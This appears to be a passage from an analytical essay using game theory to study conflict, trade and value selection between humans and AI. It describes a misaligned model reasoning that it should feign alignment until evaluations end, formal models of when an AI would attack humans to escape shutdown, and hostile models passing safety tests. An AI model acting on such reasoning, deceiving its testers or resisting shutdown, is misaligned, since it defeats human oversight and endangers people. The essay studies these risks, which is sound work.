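Salib and Goldstein look for a remedy in the law, leaving the AI's values as they are. They first consider giving AIs a right not to be needlessly deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make an AI work for them, but penalties would limit how badly they treated it. The humans' choice is now between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI's is between attacking and obeying:

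| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit** | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Exploiting the AI is the dominant strategy for humans, and an exploited AI gets more by obeying than by attacking, so peace depends on human selfishness. Salib and Goldstein observe that humans would become less safe if they grew more altruistic towards the AI. Humans with a w above 1/3 would rather ignore the AI than exploit it, and an AI that didn't care about them would then attack.

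This peace is also fragile. If a lone attacker gets 3,999 in the original game instead of 5,000, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no such right can end it. The AI must get more than 1,000 or it will attack. Humans must get more than 3,000 or they will prefer to ignore the AI, which leads it to attack. Together they need more than 4,000, but there are only 3,999 units to divide. The AI may also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that costs them money.

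Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. A contract not to attack would be useless, because an attack could leave no court to enforce it and nobody to sue. But an AI could make ordinary contracts that benefit both sides, such as one to develop a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model a trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking.

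They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

Salib and Goldstein overstate the effect of trade, though, when they describe cooperation as becoming dominant. Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual attack remains an equilibrium because a side that trades with an attacker still gets 0, while one that fights back gets 1,000.

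They also leave out discounting and say that including it would only increase the number of trades needed. But if an agent values each trade at a fraction δ of the one before, the total value of all future trades to it is 3/(1 − δ). This exceeds the victor's prize of 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an agent that discounts the future by more than about 20 per cent a year would still attack, however long the trading could continue. The model also lets the gains from trade grow while keeping the victor's prize fixed, although a capable victor could presumably use what it had seized to produce more.

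### A change of values that nobody can see

Even if training succeeds completely and the AI uses its resources exactly as humans would wish, humans may have no way to tell. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic built a misaligned version of Claude to see whether it would hide its goals during safety testing. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed every evaluation. A trustworthy AI would therefore behave well in tests, but so would a hostile one that was waiting for testing to end.

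If the AI is trustworthy, humans get 6,000 by ignoring it and 5,000 by attacking it and shutting it down. If the AI is hostile and attacks, they get 0 by ignoring it and 1,000 by attacking it. Humans therefore do better to ignore the AI only if they think it is more likely than not to be trustworthy.

For either side, write q for its confidence that the other will ignore it. With T, R, P and S as before, where defecting means attacking, and with peace better than a one-sided attack (R > T), ignoring is better when

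q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

The answer depends heavily on how bad it is to suffer an attack unprepared. The symmetric numbers in the original matrix hide a large difference here, because a human attack may consist of switching off a program, while an AI attack might kill everybody. Few people would regard extinction as just a lack of resources. This table keeps T at 5,000 and P at 1,000 and gives the confidence a side needs:

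| Value of peace (R) | If S = 0 | If S = −9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | 67% | 95% |
| 6,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 67% |

If the AI shares human goals, a mistaken attack by humans does limited damage. The AI lets them shut it down because it values the 5,000 units they keep more than anything it could save by fighting. Together, they lose 1,000 units compared with peace.

An AI that prefers peace may still attack humans if it expects them to attack. Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans, but trade makes peace worth 6,000 to each side. With S at 0, peace is the better choice for each side only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that the other won't attack. Humans are 80 per cent sure that the AI prefers peace and isn't one that would attack in any case, so judging by its goals alone they would choose peace. But the AI doesn't know this, and if it thinks there is a 60 per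 cent chance that humans have judged it hostile and will attack, it does better to attack first. Humans who realise this will attack too, even though they were right that the AI prefers peace.

Training changes only what the AI wants. Peace also requires that humans have evidence of the change and that the AI knows they find it convincing. An AI that would accept a mistaken shutdown doesn't need to know whether humans are convinced, because it won't attack first out of fear.

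### An AI that expects to be shut down

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates when the risk of shutdown makes an attack worthwhile. An AI gets a reward r for each time step it runs. At each step, humans shut it down with probability p, after which it gets nothing. It can instead confront them, which carries a one-time penalty C and lets it run forever without risk. As before, γ is its discount factor.

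If the AI stays peaceful, it can expect a total of r/[1 − γ(1 − p)]. If it confronts humans at once, it gets γr/(1 − γ) − C. Measuring the cost in units of r, confrontation is optimal when

C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/[1 − γ(1 − p)].

With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. The AI therefore fights if fighting reduces its reward by less than about 49 steps' worth. A less patient AI with γ = 0.9, facing a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, fights only if fighting reduces its reward by less than 3.74 steps' worth.

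The probability of shutdown is partly up to humans, and it changes the limit a great deal. These are the figures for γ = 0.99:

| Chance of shutdown per step | AI confronts if the cost is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never confronts |
| 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 1% | 48.7 |
| 10% | 89.8 |

An AI that loses 60 units of utility by fighting stays peaceful if the chance that humans will switch it off is 1 per cent, but fights if the chance is 10 per cent. If fear of the AI makes humans more willing to switch it off, they could therefore create the incentive to attack that they feared.

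Patience makes this AI more dangerous, whereas it made peace more attractive in Salib and Goldstein's trading game. A patient agent chooses the path with the better long-run future, which meant continued trade in that game but means freedom from shutdown here.

The result also depends on the reward function, because the model assumes that the AI values only its own operation. Suppose the off switch and the people in charge of it stay the same, but the AI cares instead about the work getting done. Suppose also that after a shutdown people would carry on the work h times as well as the AI did. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the limit on C, the cost of fighting, falls to 48.75 − 49.75h. At h = 0.5, the AI fights only if C is below about 24. When h is above 0.98, it wouldn't fight even if C were zero.

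Saklakov represents alignment differently, as a penalty for confrontation so large that no gain could outweigh it. This is the fixed dislike m again, and it has the same weakness unless it is effectively infinite. A penalty of 100 is enough for an AI with γ = 0.99, however likely a shutdown is. With γ = 0.999 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, the penalty would have to be about 908.

Saklakov also claims that a misaligned AI will confront humans under almost every reward function, citing the power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues, but the theorem doesn't support so strong a claim. In the corridor with its cupboard, the robot did best by letting its owner switch it off under a quarter of the assignments. Saklakov's own formula also allows for misaligned AIs that stay peaceful because they would lose too much by fighting.

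Humans can act first in an extended version of the model. If the AI would gain or break even by confronting humans, they shut it down first. If it would lose, mutual trust is an equilibrium. This result assumes that both sides know the AI's incentives and that humans benefit from a peaceful AI. In Salib and Goldstein's matrix, humans would shut down even a peaceful AI because they gain nothing from what it does. Saklakov grants that humans who wrongly suspect an aligned AI would also strike first, and that working out an advanced AI's incentives may require an infeasible amount of computation.

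In the model, a takeover always succeeds. If it could fail, and failure left the AI with nothing, then with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 the AI would need a chance of success above about 51 per cent for fighting to be worthwhile, even if fighting had no other downside.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

The chance of failure is central to a proposal from the research organisation Forethought. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, whatever they want the resources for. Developers would then pay them to cooperate. The training changes the shape of an AI's utility function but not what the AI wants, so a misaligned AI might still want only paperclips.

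An AI that doesn't care about people at all might have a 50 per cent chance of seizing everything by rebelling and a 50 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. If its utility is proportional to its share of resources, rebelling is worth as much to it as a guaranteed half of everything, so it will cooperate only for more than half. If its utility is the square root of its share, rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5 × √1 = 0.5. A guaranteed quarter of everything has the same utility, so it will cooperate for anything above a quarter.

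A quarter of the universe is still an impossible price. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends a utility function that levels off,

u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx),

where x is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. With α = 0.01, the AI gets almost all the utility it can ever have from the first thousand dollars, so the rest of the universe hardly tempts it. If it is certain of being paid, about $70 is enough to outweigh a 50 per cent chance of takeover. If it thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that humans will keep their promise, it wants about $394. Spread over time, that is roughly 10 cents a day. An AI with this function also doesn't become bolder as it gets richer.

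This kind of training would not change the AI's incentives in Salib and Goldstein's matrix as it stands, because every outcome there is certain and taking the square root of each payoff keeps them in the same order. Risk aversion matters when attacking is a gamble. Suppose that an attack on peaceful humans has a 60 per cent chance of winning all 6,000 units and otherwise wins nothing. An AI with linear utility prefers the attack, which wins 3,600 on average, to a certain 3,000. An AI with square-root utility prefers peace, which gives it a utility of about 55, compared with an expected 46 from attacking. But if humans attack, an AI that ignores them is certain to get nothing, so it does better by taking any chance of winning. A risk-averse AI therefore has a reason to keep the peace only if it expects humans to do the same.

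The deals need trust for a similar reason. Under the recommended function, no offer works unless the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a rebellion. An AI that is 99 per cent sure of taking over and 95 per cent sure of being paid will rebel however much it is offered. *Risk-Averse AIs* concedes that payments may not restrain extremely powerful AIs. It recommends making deals earlier, with weaker AIs that could do safety research or accept payment for revealing that they are misaligned. Such a confession would give humans evidence that ordinary tests can't provide, but the AI would have to believe that humans would pay it rather than delete it. The promise would be easier to believe if the sums were small and humans had a long record of paying them.

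The degree of risk aversion also matters. Offered a 51 per cent chance of $394 for cooperating or a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10, an AI with α = 0.01 cooperates, but one with α above about 0.07 steals. An AI with α = 0.000001 needs about $3.94 million to give up its chance of takeover, which could still be cheap for a very capable worker. But this AI is almost indifferent between $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so an experimenter who offered it only small bets could easily mistake it for risk-neutral.

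Developers can't yet give an AI a precise utility function. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that a rough preference for modest, reliable payments would be enough, and that this should be easier to achieve than full alignment because many different preferences would qualify. The preference would still have to hold when the AI faced a real chance of takeover, which developers could never safely offer it in training. Some goals may also be impossible to satisfy with money. If an AI wanted above all to stop people from doing something, they might not agree to stop for any amount it could pay.

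## Competition that decides which values survive

An AI may have exactly the values its developers hoped for and still lose out to AIs with other values. People usually decide which AIs to keep, fund or copy by looking at results, which are often material payoffs such as money earned or contracts won.

Ana is in this position when the café's owner dismisses waiters who take home too little. If she doesn't see the dismissal coming, or if she would rather share and lose the job, the owner replaces her, perhaps with somebody who cares only about their own earnings. Nobody's values have changed, but the café has lost the one waiter who shared.

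### Copying the agents that earn most

In this example, agents meet at random and play the first of the earlier matrices, with T, R, P and S equal to 4, 3, 1 and 0. Some agents have w = 0.5, so they always cooperate. The rest are selfish and always defect. A developer then copies each agent in proportion to the points it earned.

If a share x of the agents cooperate, a cooperator earns 3 from each cooperator it meets and nothing from each defector, which averages 3x. A defector earns 4 from cooperators and 1 from other defectors, which averages 4x + (1 − x) = 3x + 1. Defectors are always one point ahead, so their share grows. The share of cooperators in the next generation is 3x²/(1 + 2x). Starting from 90 per cent, it falls like this:

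| Generation | Cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.80 |
| 2 | 83% | 2.65 |
| 4 | 70% | 2.40 |
| 6 | 51% | 2.02 |
| 8 | 25% | 1.50 |
| 10 | 4% | 1.08 |

Every cooperator chose correctly by its own values throughout, including those that met a defector and earned nothing.

Copying affects w only through the agents' behavior. An agent with w = 0.3 defects in this matrix just as a selfish one does, and it leaves as many copies. Competition in this game would therefore eliminate weights above 1/3 but would not favor any smaller weight over another. If the agents played many games with different thresholds, a lower w would avoid elimination in more of them.

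Economists have studied this two-step process since 1992, when Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed treating preferences as the outcome of evolution instead of taking them as given. The method takes its name from *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach* (Güth and Kliemt, 1998). Agents choose according to their preferences, and the material success that results determines which preferences spread, even if the agents don't care about success. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a survey by Alger and Weibull (2018), finds that whether this process favours pure self-interest depends mainly on who meets whom and on whether agents can see each other's values.

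### Who meets whom

Suppose that with probability r an agent meets one of its own type, and otherwise it meets someone at random. Cooperators now average 3r + 3x(1 − r), and defectors average 1 + 3x(1 − r). Cooperators therefore average 3r − 1 more than defectors, so they spread whenever r is above 1/3, however few of them there are.

Siblings who play against each other have r = 1/2 for a rare new trait if one copy of the gene is enough to produce it, according to an analysis by the economist Theodore Bergstrom that Alger and Weibull report. Clones have r = 1. AI systems can be much more like clones than siblings, because a company can build a whole team from copies of one model.

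In the first matrix, the threshold for r happens to equal the threshold for w. In the other two it doesn't, and it also depends on which type is rare. A few cooperators can spread among defectors if r is above (P − S)/(R − S), and cooperators can keep out a few defectors if r is above (T − R)/(T − P):

| T, R, P, S | r for a few cooperators to spread | r for cooperators to keep defectors out | Between the two |
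|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Both types persist |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Depends on the starting shares |

So far the only types have been unconditional cooperators and defectors. Alger and Weibull allow any continuous utility function to arise, in a very large population where nobody can see anyone else's values. The agent that prevails has the utility

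(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x),

where π(x, y) is its material payoff when it does x and its partner does y. The second term is what it would get if its partner did the same as it does, a question in the spirit of Immanuel Kant's ethics. They call this agent *Homo moralis* and prove that it is stable when κ, the weight on that question, equals r. Any type that would behave differently is unstable.

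Such an agent never counts its partner's payoff, so it isn't an altruist. Researchers trained GPT-4o on the choices of a moral player that reasons in much the same way. In the third matrix, the agent cooperates with a cooperator if 3 exceeds 4(1 − κ) + 2κ, which requires κ above 1/2. It cooperates with a defector if 3κ exceeds 2, which requires κ above 2/3. Both thresholds match the table, as do those for the other two matrices. An agent with κ = r therefore cooperates when the matching lets cooperators leave more copies than defectors.

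When partners meet at random, r is 0, and the formula reduces to selfishness. Self-interest therefore wins under quite specific conditions, in which the population is large and well mixed and agents cannot see what others value.

### When agents can see each other's values

Enjoying revenge can benefit an agent if others know about it. Suppose that one agent can divide some resources fairly, which gives both agents 3, or grab most of them. A victim that yields gets 1 and leaves the grabber with 5, while a victim that retaliates leaves both with 0. Once the grab has happened, a selfish victim yields because 1 is better than 0. But nobody grabs from an agent that is known to enjoy revenge, so that agent gets 3 and never has to retaliate.

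If agents can't see who is vengeful, they grab as long as fewer than 40 per cent of the population would retaliate. Vengeful agents then get 0 and the others get 1, so vengefulness dies out. Güth's *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995) shows more generally how a disposition to retaliate can be an evolutionary advantage even when the damage is already done. Players also know each other's preferences in Güth and Yaari's original model, where reciprocity is stable.

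Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) compared visible and hidden values in games with a finite number of actions and two players in symmetric positions, who are drawn at random from a very large population. If values are hidden, everyone in a stable population plays an equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, as selfish agents could. In a prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. If values are visible, behaviour can be stable only if no other behaviour would give everyone more when they all adopt it. According to Alger and Weibull, mutual cooperation is then stable in their prisoner's dilemma and mutual defection is not.

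Selfish populations are unstable here because agents with suitable values can recognize one another. In the first matrix, take an agent that values mutual cooperation at 5 instead of 3 and otherwise cares about its own points. It prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (5 against 4) and to defect against a defector (1 against 0). When two such agents meet, they can cooperate and earn 3 points each, while every other meeting ends in mutual defection and gives each agent 1. If a tenth of the population has these values, those agents average 1.2 points and the selfish agents average 1.

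This works only for agents that will treat some partners differently from others. In this matrix, an agent with w = 0.5 gains nothing from recognising a defector, because it would still rather cooperate. Even the choosier agents play a stag hunt with each other, so they could end up in mutual defection and do no better than the selfish ones.

Impostors are another danger. Suppose that the choosy agents cooperate with anyone who passes a test of values, that they always pass it themselves, and that selfish agents pass a fraction e of the time. The choosy agents earn more only if

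e < 2x / (1 + 2x),

where x is now their share of the population. When they are 10 per cent of the population, the test must catch more than five in six of the selfish agents. When they are half of it, catching just over half is enough. Cooperators therefore need their most reliable test when they are rare.

Kind agents don't always do better when values are visible, either. In a game that Alger and Weibull describe, two agents that fight get −1 each, and two that give way get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. When selfish agents play each other, they fight with probability 2/3 and average 2/3. But they give way to an agent they can see always fights. Banerjee and Weibull (1995) showed that competition among fighters, peacemakers and selfish agents can settle on a fixed mixture of fighters and selfish agents. With these payoffs, 10 in every 13 agents are fighters,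 and everyone averages about 0.15.

The game can even determine the exact level of concern that survives. Bester and Güth (1998) studied pairs whose efforts x and y give the first agent a payoff of (b − x)x + cxy. When c is positive, more effort by one agent makes the other's effort more productive. They assumed that each agent can see how much the other cares about it. The stable weight on the other's payoff is then

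w = c / (2 − c).

At c = 0.5, the stable weight is 1/3. Later work extended the analysis to negative c, where the stable weight is negative (−0.2 at c = −0.5). Concern for a partner benefits an agent when c is positive because it makes the agent work harder, which makes its partner work harder too. Alger and Weibull suggest that communities that hunted big game together may have evolved more altruism than communities that competed for scarce berries.

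In these models, values affect how agents play, but *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the theory is incomplete unless values also affect which partners agents get. In the first matrix, everyone would rather meet a cooperator, since a selfish agent then gets 4 instead of 1, and an agent with w = 0.5 gets a utility of 4.5 instead of 2. If agents can see each other's values and refuse a partner, cooperators pair up and earn 3 each, and defectors are left to earn 1 each with one another. Being able to refuse a partner therefore protects even cooperators who would never defect in return. People who can't leave, such as the customers of a monopoly, don't have this protection.

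### Selection among AI systems

Natural selection requires only individuals that differ, successors that resemble them, and traits that affect how much they spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI development meets these conditions, because developers produce many systems and build on those that do well. He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to produce AI agents that replace people in their jobs, deceive others and gain power. Nobody has to intend this, and agents that don't behave this way become less common over time.

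The copying calculation supports part of Hendrycks's argument. Good values at the start aren't enough if a system earns more by giving them up, or if systems that never had them earn more. But whether selfishness brings more copies depends on how agents are matched, what others can see, and what the people who make the copies reward. Hendrycks himself proposes institutions that encourage cooperation, careful design of what AI agents want, and limits on what they can do.

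In the evolutionary theory, a high r favours agents that treat their own type well. This should worry people more than it reassures them, because humans are not copies of an AI model. A model that cooperates with its copies but exploits people would do as well inside a team as one that is good to everyone, and better overall if exploiting people brings in money.

An AI that could rewrite its own utility function might change its values before anyone replaced it. Suppose an AI wants only to plant trees, and its partners cooperate only with agents whose values they have inspected. With its original values, it gets 1 unit per game to spend on trees. If it adopts the choosy agent's values and lets its partners inspect them, it gets 3. The change is therefore worthwhile even by its original values if it still spends more than a third of its income on trees.

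Competition could push such changes very far. In a hypothetical market, many AIs depend on one another's trust, and the least trusted one goes out of business each round. If they all give their partners' interests half the weight in their utility functions, an AI that gives 51 per cent is less likely to be eliminated than the rest, so the others follow. Each round leaves less weight for trees or whatever else the AIs first wanted. Eventually their utility functions would be nearly the same, even though they began with unrelated goals.

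That outcome requires extreme conditions. A slight disadvantage must be fatal, every AI must have the same technology, and the AIs must be unable to agree on a limit. If an AI could survive by giving its partners 30 per cent, it would have no reason to give more. Different markets might also reward different values, as when fighters and selfish agents persist side by side. And this race wouldn't necessarily make agents selfish, since the winners are those that care most about their partners. People would benefit if the AIs also needed human trust.

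### Competing now and being good later

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supposes that technical alignment has succeeded and that AIs faithfully serve whatever values people give them. Developers then no longer face the disadvantage they might have had from making an AI pursue good values, but the values themselves may still put the AI at a disadvantage. However well it was trained, an AI that refuses to lie loses some deals to one that lies.

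Carlsmith separates this worry from the waste caused by competition that everyone would prefer to reduce. In an arms race, both sides would rather have fewer weapons, so both have an interest in an agreement. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will help with such agreements. He is more worried about contests in which one side's values give it a lasting advantage, because the winning side has no reason to stop.

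The usual reply relies on Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. An AI that wants people to be happy and one that wants paperclips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally use them. If this is right, a patient agent with good values should compete for resources now and use them to pursue its values later.

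Patience can be a large advantage. Suppose two charitable funds each start with £100 and earn 10 per cent a year, and one gives away 2 per cent of its money at the end of each year. After 50 years it has given away about £1,200 and has about £4,300 left. The patient fund has given nothing but has about £11,700 to give. If the size of a fund also determines who gets elected or which AIs run the economy, the patient fund has a further advantage.

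This preserves the values but gives up cooperation. An agent with w = 0.5 that wants to leave many copies would defect in the first matrix until the competition was over. If every agent in the population were secretly like this, each would earn 1 per round instead of 3, and none could safely be the first to stop defecting. An outsider couldn't tell an AI that plans to be good later from one that doesn't. Some good also can't be postponed, since a borrower whom an AI cheats today may die before the AI does anything good with the profit.

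The reply also assumes that good agents are willing to do whatever works. Carlsmith lists several values that get in the way:

- Rules against lying or stealing, which apply during the contest as well as after it.
- A wish to avoid causing suffering, when the most competitive method causes a lot of it.
- A commitment to protecting humans, who are easy to hurt and whom rivals can threaten.
- A wish to keep one's values intact across copies and successors, which takes resources that a careless rival saves.

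An agent with a fixed dislike m of defecting is in the same position as one that follows rules against lying, but an agent that cares only about final outcomes can postpone its good deeds without acting against its values.

Carlsmith thinks the hardest rivals are what he calls locusts, which value growing and consuming resources as fast as possible and have no other use for them. Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy would bring a 1 per cent boost in speed towards the next one. A locust wouldn't object to the waste, but even an AI that wanted paperclips would, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. If a 1 per cent advantage compounded at each step, locusts that started level would have twice as much as their rivals after 70 steps and about a thousand times as much after 700. Nobody could talk them into a truce either, because consuming the resources is their goal.

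A full locust is an extreme case, as Carlsmith admits. He can choose whichever rival value system best makes his point, but real competition may never produce a locust. He argues that competition still pushes values in that direction, since an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake may have an edge over one that values it only as a means. This also weakens the case for waiting, because an agent that competes for centuries may come to value competing for its own sake by the time it could stop.

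How much the locusts would win depends on facts that nobody knows, such as whether territory in space is easier to defend than to take. One commenter on the talk thinks this is about 80 per cent likely. On that view, doing nothing about locusts would lose about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. He also allows that a world of locusts might not be worthless, since building spaceships takes intelligence, and consciousness may come with intelligence. He still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least to stop values like the locusts' from spreading.

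### Rules that change the payoffs

A fine is one modest way to control competition. In the first matrix, defectors score one point more than cooperators under random matching, so an expected fine of more than one point puts cooperators ahead. If the fine is 5 points, the authorities need to catch more than one in five defections. This doesn't require anyone's values to change, and a government can impose the fine on agents whose values it can't observe.

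Reputation can also help trustworthy agents survive. According to *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net* (Güth and Kliemt, 2004), trustworthiness survives in large groups only if others can detect it, so an organisation such as eBay can charge for keeping track of people's conduct. Suppose the choosy agents can identify each other only by paying such an organisation a fee of k per game. They average 1 + 2x − k and the selfish agents average 1, so the fee is worth paying when x is above k/2. At a fee of 0.5, more than a quarter of the population must already be choosy. Somebody may therefore have to subsidise the records until choosy agents are common enough for the fee to be worth paying.

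A rule can keep agents behaving well without preserving good values. With an expected fine of 2, even selfish agents cooperate. Everyone earns 3, so selfish agents leave as many copies as those with w = 0.5. If the fines stop after a century, the population could by then contain any mixture of the two. Without the fines, competition would have eliminated the agents with w = 0.5 long before then.

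Courts can also affect values directly. Güth and Ockenfels (2000), in *Evolutionary Norm Enforcement*, show that a legal system can induce players to reward trust even when their material incentives favour exploiting it. They compare rules for reaching a verdict by how many promises selfish players keep and by whether each rule increases or reduces the number of players who are trustworthy by nature. So a court may look equally effective each year while changing how many trustworthy people there are in the population it deals with later.

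Laws are least useful where the stakes are highest, because a fine can't deter an attack that would leave no court to collect it, and one country's fines don't apply to its rivals' AI systems. If companies in a country with strict laws grow more slowly, the same problem arises between countries, which compete for military and economic power.

A world government strong enough to fix this would itself be dangerous. Preventing locusts might mean restricting what kinds of minds people can create, how fast they can reproduce and how far they can travel. Carlsmith warns that people who favour such control tend to imagine the best version of it and may instead get totalitarianism, incompetence or a world that never learns anything new. He doesn't take the success of liberal democracies as proof that decent arrangements win in the long run, because that record is only about a hundred years long.

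### What developers and buyers reward

Unlike with animals, people choose which AI systems to copy. In the copying example, the developer rewarded each agent for its own points. If the developer instead rewards each agent for its pair's total, each member of a pair scores 6 when both cooperate, 4 when one does and 2 when neither does. When a share x of the agents are cooperators, a cooperator scores 4 + 2x on average and a defector 2 + 2x, so cooperators spread even though the game and the agents have not changed.

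A company that runs a team of agents has good reason to score them this way, since it keeps everything the team earns. A buyer whose agent negotiates with other people's agents keeps only its own agent's share. In the first matrix, that buyer would do best to choose an agent that defects, as long as others can't tell. If they can tell and can refuse to deal, an agent with a reputation for honesty becomes worth paying for.

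Owners may prefer an agent that cares about something other than their profit. Alger and Weibull describe a model by Fershtman and Judd (1987) in which two firms hire managers, and each manager knows how the other is paid. For example, suppose the price is 12 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 3 units and a profit of 9. If one owner instead pays a manager to put a weight of 0.25 on profit and 0.75 on sales revenue, that manager makes 4.5 units and the rival cuts back to 2.25. The first firm's profit rises to about 10.1, and the rival's falls to about 5.1.

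When both owners choose their managers' incentives, each puts a weight of only 0.4 on profit. Each firm makes 3.6 units and earns about 6.5, less than if both had hired profit-maximisers, while customers get more goods at a lower price. An AI manager whose goals rivals could inspect would give its owner the same advantage as the bonus contract. Owners might therefore choose aggressive AIs for purely commercial reasons, which would benefit customers if it raised output but harm people if it made armed forces more aggressive towards each other.

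The evidence on what developers and buyers of AI select for is mixed. Anthropic selected for better conduct when it dropped the training that had led Claude to form cartels. But over successive releases, OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative in games while Google's became more so, so there is no sign of a common pressure towards cooperation. And if the German petrol stations' pricing algorithms did learn to stop competing, the stations' owners stood to profit from keeping them, and drivers had no say in the decision.

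Developers can also select only for traits they can observe. Suppose a company tests 100 candidate models, of which 80 are trustworthy and 20 are hostile but know how to behave in tests. If 90 per cent of the trustworthy models and 95 per cent of the hostile ones pass, the hostile share rises from 20 per cent of the candidates to 21 per cent of the models that pass. If the company improves the test so that only half of the hostile models pass, their share falls to 12 per cent. Repeating a test like the first would raise the hostile share further, even if the company sincerely wanted a trustworthy model.

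Buyers also need money to have influence. When someone in Carlsmith's audience suggested that markets reward goodness by giving people what they want, he answered that markets respond to those who can pay. Today those are mostly people, who can refuse to buy an AI that mistreats them. If AIs came to own most of the wealth, perhaps through the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, firms would compete to satisfy AIs' preferences, and an AI that was good to people would have an advantage only if other AIs cared about people too.
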